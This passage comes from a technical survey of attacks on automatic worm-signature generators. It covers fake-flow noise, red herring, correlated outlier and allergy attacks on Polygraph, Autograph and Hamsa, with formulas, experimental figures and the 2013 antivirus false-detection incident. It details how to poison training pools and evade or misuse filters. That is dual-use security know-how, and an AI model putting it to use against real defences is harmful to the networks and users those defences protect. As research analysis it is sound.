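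Newsome and colleagues had advised generating all three types of signature and using whichever worked best, so an attacker had to spoil all three. Perdisci and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests, with five worm flows in the pool and one or two fakes for each. They counted a conjunction or token-subsequence signature as spoiled if it didn't match the worm, and a Bayes signature as spoiled if its false-positive rate was above 1% at a threshold that still caught the worm. They considered 1% intolerable for a signature that blocks traffic. They did 45 runs with fragments of one pair of strings and 20 with fragments of another. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

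| Signature type | 45 runs, one fake | 45 runs, two fakes | 20 runs, one fake | 20 runs, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three together | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

In the table, with one fake per worm flow, all three signature types failed together in 20 of the 45 runs and in 4 of the 20 runs, so Polygraph still produced at least one useful signature in most runs. This contradicts Perdisci and colleagues' statement that 50% noise could keep Polygraph from producing useful signatures most of the time. The attack succeeded in most runs only with two fakes per worm flow, which makes the noise level 67%, still below 80%. Even a 20% success rate would be worthwhile for a worm's author, since the fakes take little effort to send. Perdisci and colleagues also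 suggested combining the fakes with red herring attacks, in which the worm itself carries unnecessary strings for a while, so that a signature that worked by luck would soon stop working.

The experiments favor the attacker in one respect, because the text for the fragments came from the same network as the traffic in the innocuous pool. A real attacker would usually have to use traffic recorded elsewhere. Perdisci and colleagues expected the strings to be common on other networks too, which is plausible for browser headers, but they didn't test it. They also said the attack would work on every generator of this kind, though they ran it only on their version of Polygraph. For Nemean, a generator that groups connections partly by their byte frequencies, they argued that shuffled copies would be grouped with the worm, leaving the group without any useful common strings.

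Two other groups provide some independent support. *Hamsa*, by Li, Sanghi and colleagues, was presented at the same 2006 symposium. It gives an example in which 1% noise misleads Polygraph's clustering. The suspicious pool holds 99 copies each of three worm variants and one fake for each variant. All the worm flows share three exploit strings, but each variant also shares four other strings, equally rare in normal traffic, with its fake. Polygraph first groups the identical copies and then merges each group with its fake, because four strings match less normal traffic than three. The example is a calculation, not an experiment, and a worm that sent 99 identical copies of each variant would be barely polymorphic. But it shows that the content of the noise matters more than its share of the pool. Learning theory likewise distinguishes random noise from malicious noise.

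Kong, Jhi and colleagues later repeated the attack in *SAS*, using 400 worm flows from CLET, an existing program for making code polymorphic, and 400 fakes built as Perdisci and colleagues had described. Signatures from Polygraph and from Hamsa, a newer generator, each missed more than 20% of attacks. This was a serious failure, but less complete than in the original tests. Kong and colleagues didn't know in advance which strings were essential to the exploit, so they relied on thorough shuffling to break them up and couldn't remove them deliberately, which may have made their fakes less effective.

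### Keeping the fakes out

Perdisci and colleagues considered two ways to weaken the attack on Bayes signatures. One was to discard suspicious flows that contain fragments of common strings. They doubted this would work, because the attacker chooses the strings and the fragment length and can change both over time. A filter would have to look for every possible fragment of a very large set of strings, which would be slow. The filter might also discard strings that a correct signature needs.

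Perdisci and colleagues also proposed letting each byte of a flow count towards only one token. In the example above, a normal request containing ABCDEFGHIJ would then match at most two five-letter fragments, ABCDE and FGHIJ, and score 3.2, well below the worm's 8.5. An attacker could respond by cutting several different strings into pieces that don't overlap. But a normal request would then need to contain several of those strings to outscore the worm, and fewer requests do, so they expected far fewer false positives. They didn't run this version. The one-token rule looks like a worthwhile fix for Bayes signatures, but it doesn't protect the clustering that the other two types depend on.

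*LISABETH* (Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) proposed limiting how many flows from any one source address reach the signature generator, so that a single infected machine couldn't fill the pool with fakes. This wouldn't help much against a worm that sends one fake with each copy of itself, because every infected machine would still contribute worm flows and fakes in equal numbers. A strict limit of one flow per address could do more against the attack on clustering, which depends on pairing each worm flow with its own fake, because both would rarely enter the pool. It wouldn't weaken the attack on Bayes signatures, in which all the fakes use the same fragments. Cavallaro and colleagues didn't measure the filter's effect, because they had to turn it off for their tests, in which all the worm flows came from one address.

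Kong and colleagues tried to filter out the fakes with a system that treats the bytes of each flow as machine code and discards any that don't form meaningful instructions. Shuffled copies of a worm contain almost none of the working code that a real worm needs, so they drop out before the system builds a signature. The fakes had no effect on the system's error rates in tests, but the tests didn't include fakes with plausible code, the obvious next step for an attacker.

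Perdisci and colleagues considered the flow classifier the real weakness. Polygraph focused on coping with noise after it entered the suspicious pool and left the design of the classifier to others. As long as attackers can put flows of their choice into the pool, they can look for other ways to mislead whatever algorithm processes them. Perdisci and colleagues recommended combining several host and network sensors that take into account what a flow does as well as the bytes it contains.

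Newsome, Karp and Song, who designed Polygraph, largely agreed. In *Paragraph* (2006), they accepted that tolerating random noise was not enough and argued that a sound flow classifier would prevent the attack. They proposed host-based analysis, which runs the real server software and checks whether a flow takes it over. A fake flow exploits nothing, so it would never enter the suspicious pool. However, such monitoring slows a server considerably. Perdisci and colleagues had left it out of their study because, they argued, it worked mainly for worms that attack applications and not for those, such as Sasser, that attack the operating system. Newsome and colleagues also pointed out that a worm can mislead the learner even if every flow in the suspicious pool is a genuine attack, which no flow classifier can prevent.

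## Red herring attacks: correct labels that mislead, 2006

The fake flows that Perdisci and colleagues described worked only if the flow classifier let them into the suspicious pool. In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues assumed a perfect classifier, so the pool contained only real worm flows, and showed that Polygraph could still fail. The attacker also writes the real worm flows. The exploit dictates some of their bytes, but the attacker can add others, and a signature generator that looks for what the flows have in common can't distinguish the necessary bytes from the added ones.

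Newsome and colleagues used the term "delusive adversary" for an attacker whose training samples all have correct labels but misleading content. Kearns and Li's limit therefore doesn't apply. However, later theorists studied a version of malicious noise, which Mahloujifar describes as "mistake-free", in which the adversary chooses examples but can't mislabel them.

The idea had already appeared in the 2005 paper on Polygraph. Newsome and colleagues tested a worm that set each of about 900 free bytes to one of only two values instead of choosing them at random. The flows therefore shared many strings by chance, and Polygraph needed more samples before its conjunction and token-subsequence signatures were general enough. The paper also named the red herring attack and noted that Polygraph would have to make a new signature each time the worm dropped one of its unnecessary tokens. *Paragraph*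 worked out how long a worm could keep forcing Polygraph to make new signatures.

### Tokens that appear at random

In the randomized red herring attack, the worm's author chooses α spurious tokens and includes each of them in each copy of the worm with probability p. A conjunction signature consists of the tokens that occur in every flow in the suspicious pool. The chance that a given spurious token has occurred in all of s samples is pˢ, so on average α·pˢ spurious tokens end up in the signature. A new copy of the worm matches only if it contains all of them. The expected false-negative rate is therefore

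F(s) = 1 − p^(α·pˢ).

With α = 400 and p = 0.995, pˢ is 0.606 after 100 samples, so the signature still contains about 242 spurious tokens. A new copy of the worm has a 99.5% chance of containing any given one of them but only a 30% chance of containing all 242, so the signature misses 70% of copies. After 500 samples, about 33 spurious tokens remain and the signature misses 15%. The formula slightly overestimates the miss rate because it treats the number of remaining tokens as fixed at its average. The exact expected rate is 1 − [1 − (1 − p)pˢ]^α, which is lower by less than a tenth of a percentage point for 100 samples.

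With a low p, the spurious tokens drop out of the signature quickly, but any that remain are often missing from new copies. With a high p, they stay in the signature longer but cause fewer false negatives at any one time. The table shows the false-negative rates the formula gives for α = 400.

| Worm samples collected | p = 0.9 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 85% | 33% |
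| 50 | 20% | 79% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 200 | below 0.01% | 52% | 28% |
| 500 | below 0.01% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | below 0.01% | 1.3% | 14% |

For a given s, the false-negative rate is greatest at p = e^(−1/s), which is 0.995 for 200 samples. (Newsome and colleagues gave 0.999 as the best value for 500 samples, but their formula puts it at 0.998.) Substituting this p into the formula gives a maximum of

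F(s) = 1 − e^(−α/(e·s)).

With 400 spurious tokens, Polygraph would need about 1,400 samples to be sure of missing fewer than 10% of the worm's copies whatever p the attacker chose, and about 14,600 to be sure of missing fewer than 1%. Without the attack, it needed three. The signature eventually becomes accurate, as learning theory predicts for correctly labeled examples from a fixed distribution, but the number of samples required grows in proportion to the number of spurious tokens, α, which the attacker also chooses.

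This is the only attack in the paper that Newsome and colleagues describe as a working implementation. They took a real exploit for the ATPhttpd web server, which needs 800 bytes of padding to overflow a buffer, and divided the padding into 400 two-byte tokens. Each token held its own position number with probability p and a random value otherwise. Because the spurious tokens replaced existing padding, they did not make the worm longer. Newsome and colleagues then trained Polygraph's conjunction learner on s copies and tested the signature on 1,000 more. They tried p = 0.9 and p = 0.995, and the measured rates agreed with the formula for both. A worm author who wanted more tokens could add header lines to the request.

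### Dropping one token at a time

In the dropped red herring attack, every copy of the worm at first contains all α spurious tokens, so Polygraph includes all of these tokens in the signature. Once the signature is in use, the worm leaves out one spurious token, and the signature misses every copy. When Polygraph captures one of these copies, it removes the missing token from the signature, and the worm leaves out the next. If each update takes only one new sample, the false-negative rate stays at 100% until Polygraph has collected α samples and then falls to zero.

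Newsome and colleagues present this as a theorem, though it follows almost directly from their assumptions, and they report no test of the attack on Polygraph. They also assume that Polygraph adds new samples to the old ones. If Polygraph trained only on the latest samples, the worm could bring back tokens it had already dropped, and the signature might never become accurate.

The worm has to detect when a new signature is in use. Newsome and colleagues thought the timing need not be exact, since dropping a token too early only wastes it and dropping one late does little harm. Cavallaro and colleagues pointed out that the copies of the worm also have to act together. If copies with different spurious tokens reach the same suspicious pool, a conjunction signature will leave out the tokens they don't share. Building a fixed order for dropping tokens into the worm would reduce this problem,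 because only a copy that ran ahead of the others would then waste tokens. The randomized attack needs no coordination beyond a shared list of tokens, and no information about the signature.

The clustering that Polygraph uses to cope with noise doesn't help against either attack. Suppose the copies in one cluster share the exploit's tokens and the spurious tokens 1, 2 and 3, while those in another share the exploit's tokens and 2, 3 and 4. If Polygraph merges the clusters, the signature requires the exploit's tokens plus 2 and 3. If it keeps them separate and uses both signatures, a new copy must also contain 1 or 4 to match, so more copies escape.

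### How far the worm would spread

To estimate what the delay would cost, Newsome and colleagues modeled a worm that attacks addresses at random. There are N = 2³² addresses in all, V = 1,000,000 of them belong to vulnerable hosts, and the signature generator monitors L = 1,000. Each time the worm tries a monitored address, the generator gains a sample and every host receives the new signature at once. Let U(s) be the number of vulnerable hosts that are still uninfected when the generator has s samples, so that U(0) = V. Then

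U(s) = U(s − 1) · (1 − F(s − 1)/N)^(N/L).

The worm makes an average of about 4.3 million (N/L) attempts between samples. Each attempt reaches a particular host with probability 1/N and gets past the signature with probability F. While F is 100%, the worm therefore infects about one in 1,000 of the remaining vulnerable hosts per sample. The worm's speed doesn't change this fraction, because a faster worm also produces samples faster.

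Newsome and colleagues assumed the generator needs five samples of an ordinary polymorphic worm. By the time it has them, the worm has infected 4,990 hosts, or 0.499% of the total (the paper prints .0499%). With 400 spurious tokens, the dropped attack raises the number infected to 330,000, and the randomized attack with p = 0.999 raises it to 305,000.

A high p is best for the attacker, even though it gives the lowest false-negative rates at the start. The worm's spread depends on the sum of those rates over all samples, and with p = 0.999 they decline very slowly. The same equation gives about 230,000 infected hosts for p = 0.995 and only about 40,000 for p = 0.9. As p approaches 1, the sum approaches α, which is also the sum for the dropped attack, so each spurious token adds at most about one sample's worth of spreading.

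Several of the model's assumptions favor the defense. The generator recognizes every worm flow that reaches it, and every host receives a new signature the moment a new sample arrives. If each update took one minute, the dropped attack with 400 tokens would give the worm at least 400 minutes to spread freely. Slammer reached most of its victims in ten minutes. The worm in the model also wastes attempts on hosts it has already infected. A better-designed worm could divide the addresses among its copies and try the addresses most likely to be monitored only after the others.

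Other assumptions favor the attacker. Nobody patches a host or stops the worm by other means, and in the dropped attack, news of a new signature reaches every copy of the worm immediately. The most important assumption is that only 1,000 of 4.3 billion addresses are monitored. With 10,000 monitored, the dropped attack would infect about 39,000 hosts instead of 330,000. The attacker could offset this with ten times as many spurious tokens, which would take 8,000 bytes at two bytes each. The 33% is therefore better read as an illustration of how the outcome depends on the ratio of spurious tokens to monitored addresses than as a forecast.

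### Why Bayes signatures resist red herrings

A flow can match a Bayes signature without containing every token, because only the sum of the scores counts, but a badly chosen threshold would still leave the signature open to the dropped red herring attack. Suppose the exploit string scores 9.2 and the worm also carries 20 spurious tokens that score 9 each, for a total of 189.2. If the generator chose the highest threshold that still caught every captured worm, it would set it at 189.2, and the worm could then escape by dropping one spurious token.

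Polygraph instead sets its threshold by the false-positive rate on the innocuous pool. Spurious tokens that never occur in normal traffic don't change the scores of normal requests, so they don't change the threshold either. If the threshold is 5, a worm that drops all 20 spurious tokens will still score 9.2, enough for the signature to catch it. The randomized attack also fails, since adding spurious tokens can only raise the worm's score, not the threshold.

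This defense works only if the spurious tokens are absent from the innocuous pool. Newsome and colleagues found an attack that uses tokens from normal traffic.

### Making normal traffic look worse than the worm

In the correlated outlier attack, the attacker looks for a type of request that makes up a small share of normal traffic, perhaps 5%, and contains several tokens that rarely occur elsewhere. The attacker then puts a random selection of these tokens in each copy of the worm. The tokens become suspicious because worms contain them, so a normal request with the whole set can score higher than a worm with only part of it.

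Let α be the number of spurious tokens and β the fraction of them in each copy of the worm. Each token occurs in a share q of normal requests, and the exploit's own tokens occur together in a share w. A spurious token then scores ln(β/q), and the exploit's tokens score ln(1/w) between them. A normal request that contains all the spurious tokens scores α·ln(β/q), while a worm flow scores βα·ln(β/q) + ln(1/w). The normal request scores at least as high if

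(1 − β)·α·ln(β/q) ≥ ln(1/w).

The spurious tokens that a worm flow lacks must together outweigh the exploit. The attack also requires β to be greater than q, since otherwise Polygraph wouldn't treat the tokens as suspicious.

With α = 10, β = 30%, q = 5% and w = 0.01%, each spurious token scores 1.8. A copy of the worm contains three of these tokens and the exploit, for a total score of 14.6. A normal request with all ten spurious tokens scores 17.9, and one with nine scores 16.1. A threshold low enough to catch the worm would block about 5% of normal traffic. Polygraph would reject that threshold if its false-positive limit was below 5%, and the signature would then miss every copy of the worm. An operator who raised the limit to stop the worm would also block the type of request the worm's author had selected.

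Newsome and colleagues called these inseparability attacks, because no threshold gives both few false positives and few false negatives. Collecting more copies of the worm doesn't help the generator, because β and q stay the same. With red herrings, by contrast, each new sample can improve the signature.

The attacker has to guess q without seeing the innocuous pool, but a rough guess is enough. In the example, the attack works for any q up to about 8%, or up to about 26% with 100 spurious tokens. q can be low as long as requests containing all the spurious tokens are common enough to exceed the false-positive limit. These ranges come from the inequality, which assumes that all the spurious tokens are equally common and that some normal requests contain all of them. Newsome and colleagues plotted the ranges but reported no test on recorded traffic. Experiments by Perdisci and colleagues support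 the mechanism indirectly, since normal web requests also outscored the worm in them, but half of the suspicious pool was fake flows. The correlated outlier attack needs no fake flows, so a better flow classifier wouldn't stop it.

The same approach could work against spam filters that use Bayes scores. Spammers were already adding harmless words to lower the scores, but that fails against Polygraph, which ignores tokens that are more common in normal traffic than in worms. A correlated outlier attack would use words that tend to occur together in one kind of legitimate email, such as the jargon of a profession or the phrases of a job offer. The filter would then have to let the spam through or risk blocking legitimate email of that kind. Newsome and colleagues didn't test this attack on a spam filter either.

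The 2006 attacks were tailored to particular learners, and a different learner might have done better. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) later proved that an attacker can force mistakes on any signature generator that relies on patterns of this kind. They stressed in their slides that this holds even if all the labels are accurate.

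### Poisoning either pool

If the flow classifier isn't perfect, the attacker can strengthen the correlated outlier attack by sending fake flows that contain all the spurious tokens and no exploit. When a fraction f of the suspicious pool is fake, the share of suspicious flows that contain a given spurious token rises from β to f + (1 − f)β, and the share that contain the exploit falls from 1 to 1 − f. Both changes raise the scores of normal requests with all the spurious tokens relative to the worm's score. If half the pool is fake in the earlier example, such a request scores 25.6 and the worm 16.2. The highest q at which the attack works rises from 8% to about 19%, or to about 35% if 90% of the pool is fake. With enough fakes, the worm doesn't have to carry any spurious tokens, and the attack is similar to the one by Perdisci and colleagues.

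An attacker can also poison the innocuous pool. The obvious way is to plant requests that contain the exploit's tokens. Newsome and colleagues had defended against this in 2005 by using month-old innocuous traffic. Attackers would then have to plant the requests a month before releasing the worm, and operators might patch the flaw in the meantime.

*Paragraph* pointed out that the delay doesn't help against the correlated outlier attack, because the spurious tokens don't depend on the exploit. An attacker who has not yet found a flaw can make up a set of tokens, such as ten meaningless header lines, and send harmless requests that contain all of them. Months later, the attacker finds a flaw and writes a worm that carries a few of these tokens in each copy. By then the planted requests are old enough to be in the innocuous pool. Since nobody else uses these tokens, the attacker no longer has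 to guess which strings occur together in normal traffic, and can estimate q from the number of requests sent.

Very few planted requests might be enough. For their 2005 tests, Newsome and colleagues reported a false-positive limit of 0.001% and an innocuous pool of 45,111 web requests. A single planted request that outscored the worm would have exceeded that limit, since it would have been 0.002% of the pool. In their pool of 500,000 requests to a domain-name server, six would have exceeded it. A higher limit would require more planted requests, but it would also let the signature block more legitimate traffic.

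Newsome and colleagues derived the conditions for poisoning the suspicious pool and plotted them for several shares of fake flows. They relied on the same conditions for the innocuous pool, and they report no experiment on poisoning either pool. The 2005 paper had suggested another defense, running monitors at many sites, each with its own innocuous pool. An attacker would then have to send the planted requests to every site. That would take more work, but an attacker who hasn't yet found a flaw has plenty of time, and sites have little reason to block the requests because they are harmless.

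## Allergy attacks: making a filter block legitimate traffic, 2006 to 2013

The correlated outlier attack could force an operator to block some normal requests, but its purpose was to get a worm through. Someone who only wants to shut down a service doesn't need a worm. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed how an outsider can induce a signature generator to produce signatures that match legitimate traffic, so that the filter at the edge of the network blocks it. They called this an allergy attack. The blocking continues until somebody removes the bad signature, whereas an ordinary flood of packets does harm only while the attacker keeps sending.

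The attacker has to get flows into the suspicious pool and craft them so that the generator extracts the desired string. The flows don't have to exploit anything, so a copy of a normal request is often enough.

### Teaching Autograph to block a web page

Chung and Mok tried the attack on Autograph, whose flow classifier treats an outside address as a scanner after a few failed connections. The attacker's machines can cause these failures by contacting random addresses. It is faster to send connection requests with a combination of control flags that never occurs in normal traffic, since most networks reject them. Once Autograph has listed the machines as scanners, they connect to the real web server and repeatedly send the request that the attacker wants to block. Autograph then makes signatures from the pieces of content that these flows share.

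Autograph's one safeguard was a blacklist. During a training period, an operator checked the signatures by hand and blacklisted those that matched normal traffic. Autograph would then not use any part of a blacklisted string as a signature. Chung and Mok assumed the worst case for the attacker, in which the blacklist already covered every block of the target request.

An invented example shows how the attack got around the blacklist. Suppose Autograph ends a block after the bytes "s/" but never makes a block shorter than eight bytes. It divides the address /sport/results/today.html into "/sport/results/" and "today.html", which are both on the blacklist. The attacker sends only the fragment "lts/today.html". Ending the block after "lts/" would make it too short, so Autograph continues to the end of the fragment. The resulting block, "lts/today.html", isn't part of either blacklisted string,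 but every request for the page contains it.

A real attacker wouldn't know where the block boundaries were, so Chung and Mok cut fragments from the request at random. In each round, two machines sent the same 30 fragments 50 times each. The targets were three pages on the researchers' university website, and the blacklist also covered requests for five related pages. The researchers tried fragments of 40 to 160 bytes and a range of block sizes. Whenever the fragments were at least as long as the minimum block, at least eight rounds out of ten produced a signature that blocked the target. Many of the signatures also blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, because the fragments included text that the browser sent each time.

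Chung and Mok recorded the attack traffic and fed it to Autograph offline, so the suspicious pool contained no traffic from other scans or worms. They argued that twenty machines sending more copies would outweigh such traffic, but they didn't test this.

### Other generators, and one that resisted

Chung and Mok also analyzed eight other systems on paper. Honeycomb looked even easier to attack than Autograph. An attacker could send the target request to many random addresses, and once several copies reached the honeypot, the longest string they shared would be the request itself. For EarlyBird, the request would have to travel from about 30 source addresses to about 30 destinations, but Chung and Mok believed the attacker could forge the source addresses.

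Some systems collected flows only after detecting a real attack on a server, which made an allergy attack harder but not impossible. TaintCheck, for example, detects when network data overwrites an address the program is about to jump to, and its designers suggested using the first three bytes of the new address as a signature. An attacker could attempt a real takeover with an address that starts with three bytes from a normal request. TaintCheck would stop the takeover and then block normal requests containing those bytes.

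The exception was Vigilante, which replays a detected attack and works out the conditions an input must meet to take over the program in the same way. A normal request doesn't meet those conditions, so the resulting filter lets it through. Chung and Mok concluded that the other generators were vulnerable because they extracted strings without analyzing what each string contributed to an attack. Attackers also benefited when a generator used one property to flag a flow as suspicious and a different one in the signature, as Autograph did.

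### Checking signatures against normal traffic

The obvious defense is to discard any signature that matches too much recorded normal traffic, as Polygraph and Hamsa did with their innocuous pools. In 2006 Chung and Mok doubted that a generator could store and search enough traffic quickly. In their next paper, *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), they argued that the check would fail even if it were fast, and described two attacks that get past it.

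The first, which they called type II, blocks traffic that doesn't exist yet when the operator records the corpus. Singh and colleagues had mentioned the idea in their 2004 paper on EarlyBird, with an example in which the attacker knew the text of an unreleased document. Chung and Mok noticed that attackers often don't need inside knowledge, because many changes in web traffic are predictable from the date. CNN.com put the date in the addresses of its stories, so a signature such as "/02/24/" matches almost nothing until 24 February and then matches the day's news. Amazon.com stored a session time in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request, and the cookie expired after a week. If the corpus is more than a week old, seven signatures can cover every value that current visitors' cookies may hold.

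The second attack, type III, divides normal traffic into small pieces and blocks each with its own signature. It works because normal traffic is diverse and generators have to accept signatures that match a little of it, typically up to 1%. Google.com, for example, gave each user a cookie with a 16-digit hexadecimal identifier. The first two digits have 256 possible values, each of which began between 0.33% and 0.47% of the identifiers in Chung and Mok's samples. A signature for any one value stays under the 1% limit, but signatures for all 256 together block everyone who has the cookie.

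Search terms are diverse too. Even the most popular term of February 2007, "myspace", made up only 1.07% of searches, according to the company Hitwise. Searches for each of three American presidential candidates made up less than 0.01%, so Chung and Mok thought an attacker could block all searches for one candidate, though they didn't test this.

### Measuring the damage

Blocking a news site's front page does more harm than blocking an old story. To account for this, Chung and Mok adapted PageRank, the method that Google's founders published for ranking web pages. Their simulated visitor starts at the site's front page. At each step the visitor clicks a random link on the current page with probability 0.85 and otherwise leaves. Let R(q) be the expected number of times the visitor sees page q, with R = 0 for blocked pages, and let L(q) be the number of links on q. The probability that the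 visitor clicks on a blocked page before leaving is

BLP = Σ 0.85 · R(q) / L(q),

where the sum runs over every link from an available page q to a blocked page. Chung and Mok called this the broken link probability. If the front page has 100 links, ten of them to blocked pages, and the visitor never returns to it, these links contribute 0.85 · 10/100 = 8.5%. Broken links deeper in the site add to the total.

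From 16 February to 9 March 2007, Chung and Mok collected the links on CNN.com twice a day. With a fully up-to-date corpus, one date signature produced a broken link probability of up to 12% by nine in the morning on a weekday and up to 20% by noon. With a week-old corpus, the attacker could use the last seven dates at once, and the probability was 25% to 30% as soon as the signatures were in place. The divide-and-conquer attack used ten-byte strings from the addresses of less popular pages. Fifty of these signatures produced a broken link probability of more than 25%, and 100 produced one of more than 60%.

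| Site | What the signatures match | Number of signatures | Damage | Corpus | Tested on Polygraph and Hamsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN.com | dates in addresses | 7 | over 25% of visits | 7 days old | yes |
| Amazon.com | session times in cookies | 7 | nearly all requests | over 7 days old | no |
| CNN.com | less popular pages | 100 | over 60% of visits | fresh | yes |
| Google.com | first two digits of user identifiers | 256 | nearly all requests | any age | yes |

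In the tests, Chung and Mok filled the suspicious pool with three copies of each string they wanted as a signature. Hamsa and two of Polygraph's signature types, conjunction and token-subsequence, produced the whole set in a single run. Polygraph's Bayes signatures took longer, because Polygraph applies the 1% limit to all the strings in a Bayes signature together. Only two Google prefixes, at about 0.39% each, fit under the limit, so the 256 prefixes took about 130 runs, or almost a day at one run every ten minutes.

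The paper's abstract gives the damage as 10% to 100% of HTTP requests to the three sites, but the evidence is narrower. The CNN figures are shares of visits that run into a blocked page, not shares of requests. Chung and Mok built both the corpus and the test traffic for CNN from their model of a randomly clicking visitor. The close match between predicted and measured damage therefore confirms that the generators accepted the signatures, but not that real readers would have run into blocked pages as often. Chung and Mok also used their own version of Hamsa, without its rule that a token must occur in at least 15% of the suspicious flows. With that rule, the attack would need several rounds of six signatures each. The Google result is the most convincing because it uses real cookies and doesn't depend on how people browse.

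### What better checking would cost

A fresher corpus greatly weakens the attack on future traffic, since the attacker can no longer use dates that have already passed. But it also makes it easier to plant a worm's strings in the innocuous pool shortly before releasing the worm, which is why Newsome and colleagues had recommended month-old traffic.

Collecting the corpus over a longer period, as Hamsa's designers suggested, doesn't solve this. Suppose a date occurs in 20% of traffic on its own day and in none of the previous 30 days. Its average over the 31 days is 0.65%, so its signature passes a 1% test. If yesterday's date occurred in 20% of traffic yesterday and 10% today, it averages 0.97% and its signature also passes.

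A stricter limit works well against the divide-and-conquer attack on CNN. With a limit of 0.01%, more than 1,000 signatures gave less than a 2% chance of a broken link. Google's identifiers would require prefixes of four hexadecimal digits, of which there are 65,536. But with a stricter limit, fewer planted requests are needed to make the generator discard a good signature, and there is little room for accidental matches like the 0.007% in Perdisci and colleagues' corpus.

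Operators could also test each signature on new traffic before deploying it. A one-day trial would catch a signature that matches today's date but not one that matches a date next week, and each of the small Google signatures would pass a trial of any length. Worms also spread too fast for this delay. Chung and Mok cite a simulation in which filters had to react within ten minutes to protect 90% of vulnerable machines from a worm that made 40 attempts a second. The generator could instead deploy signatures at once and withdraw any that suddenly begin to match a lot of traffic, but a correct signature also does this when a worm breaks out, so the generator would withdraw it too.

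Human review before deployment is too slow for the same reason, and Chung and Mok expected administrators to turn off a system that required such review. Reviewing signatures after deployment is more promising, because anyone who sees "/02/24/" in a list of worm signatures will recognize the problem. The damage from the date attack might therefore last hours rather than days. Finding several hundred harmful signatures among genuine ones would take much longer. The most thorough remedy is a generator like Vigilante that examines how an attack works, but it needs a separate detector for each type of host and takes longer to produce a signature.

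### Printer software that looked like malware

No published case shows an outsider using a worm-signature generator this way in practice. The closest evidence comes from antivirus companies, which by 2013 received so many new files that they automatically classified most of them and wrote signatures. They also exchanged samples and verdicts, partly through VirusTotal, which scans uploaded files with many antivirus products and passes the results to their makers.

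On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software started flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility program as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013) reported in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. On 6 March, someone had submitted hundreds of clean files containing inserted fragments of detection patterns from Microsoft and other companies.

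According to the slides for the talk, Batchelder and Jia (2013), *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the inserted fragments led Microsoft's system to treat the files as disguised malware. But the signature it generated matched the clean code around the fragments, so it also matched the original programs. Chung and Mok had identified this weakness, in which a system flags a sample because of one part but takes the signature from another.

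Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 such files between 6 March and 12 April, all submitted to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address. From late April they found about 2,000 junk files, apparently built to match the short checksums of other files. One type of Microsoft signature relied on these checksums, which are numbers computed from a file's contents, and the junk files almost caused another false detection. Microsoft responded by detecting doctored clean files automatically and requiring a match on SHA-1, a much longer fingerprint, for that type of signature.

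The affected company observed the false detections and the doctored files itself, but the attackers' aims are inferences, which the slides label as assumed. Batchelder and Jia also described a possible next stage, in which an attacker would make an antivirus product disable a chosen victim's software. They searched three months of records for such a case and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

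Other companies' experiments support the claim that false verdicts could spread. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, presented an experiment in 2010 in which it labeled ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had flagged them. The head of Dr.Web, a competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files without calling them malicious. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all products did a week later.

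The source of the 2013 files remains unknown. In August 2015 a Reuters story, which iTnews ran as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, quoted two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab. They alleged that the company had sent doctored files to VirusTotal for years to make Microsoft, AVG and Avast flag clean software. The company denied it. In *the abracadabra of anonymous sources*, its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote that the company's own products had wrongly flagged the game platform Steam and two other programs in November 2012, after an unknown party had submitted altered copies for months. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit.

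## Sturdier signature generators and the limits proved in 2008

The attacks on Autograph and Polygraph each exploited a particular algorithm, so a better algorithm might have resisted them. Hamsa, a 2006 generator, came with a proof that a worm's author could not mislead it under certain assumptions. Other researchers soon found attacks that the proof didn't cover, and a more general proof in 2008 established limits on every generator of this kind.

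### Hamsa's guarantee

Hamsa's signatures resemble Polygraph's conjunctions but also specify how many times each token must occur. They ignore the order of the tokens because a worm could obscure that order by scattering extra copies of the exploit's tokens through its free bytes. Li and colleagues defined the best signature as the one that matches the most flows in the suspicious pool without matching more than a set share of the innocuous pool. They proved that finding this signature is NP-hard when the suspicious pool contains noise, so Hamsa builds its signature greedily, one token at a time.

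At step i, Hamsa considers only tokens that would leave the signature matching at most a set share, u(i), of the innocuous pool. Among these, it picks the one that leaves the signature matching the largest number of suspicious flows. In one example, the limits u(1) to u(5) are 20%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%.

The proof assumes that the exploit's own tokens meet these limits. One token must occur in at most 20% of normal flows, that token and a second together in at most 8%, and so on. The worm's author can put anything in the rest of the flow.

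Suppose the suspicious pool holds 80 worm flows and 20 harmless ones. The exploit's rarest token occurs in all 80 worm flows, so the token that Hamsa picks first must occur in at least 80 flows. At most 20% of the harmless flows, or four, contain it, so at least 76 worm flows do. By the same reasoning, the next four choices lose at most 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% of 20 flows. The total loss is at most seven worm flows, or 8.75% of the 80. In general, if noise makes up a share f of the pool and σ is the sum of the limits, the signature misses at most

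σ · f / (1 − f)

of the worm flows in the pool. With 5% noise, that is 1.84%.

Hamsa also handles the example in which 1% noise misled Polygraph's clustering. Each exploit string occurs in 297 of the 300 flows and each misleading string in only 100, so Hamsa picks the exploit strings.

Li and colleagues tested Hamsa on five synthetic worms, with ordinary traffic making up as much as 70% of the pool. Its signatures missed none of 5,000 other copies of each worm. This is far better than the theorem guarantees. The limits used in the tests add up to about 30%, which would allow a signature to miss 70% of the worm flows at that noise level. In another test, each copy of a worm carried 40 tokens taken from the harmless flows in the same pool. Hamsa still found the right signature in both trials, while Polygraph's signature missed every worm. Hamsa was also 64 to 361 times faster than Polygraph.

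### Attacks outside the proof

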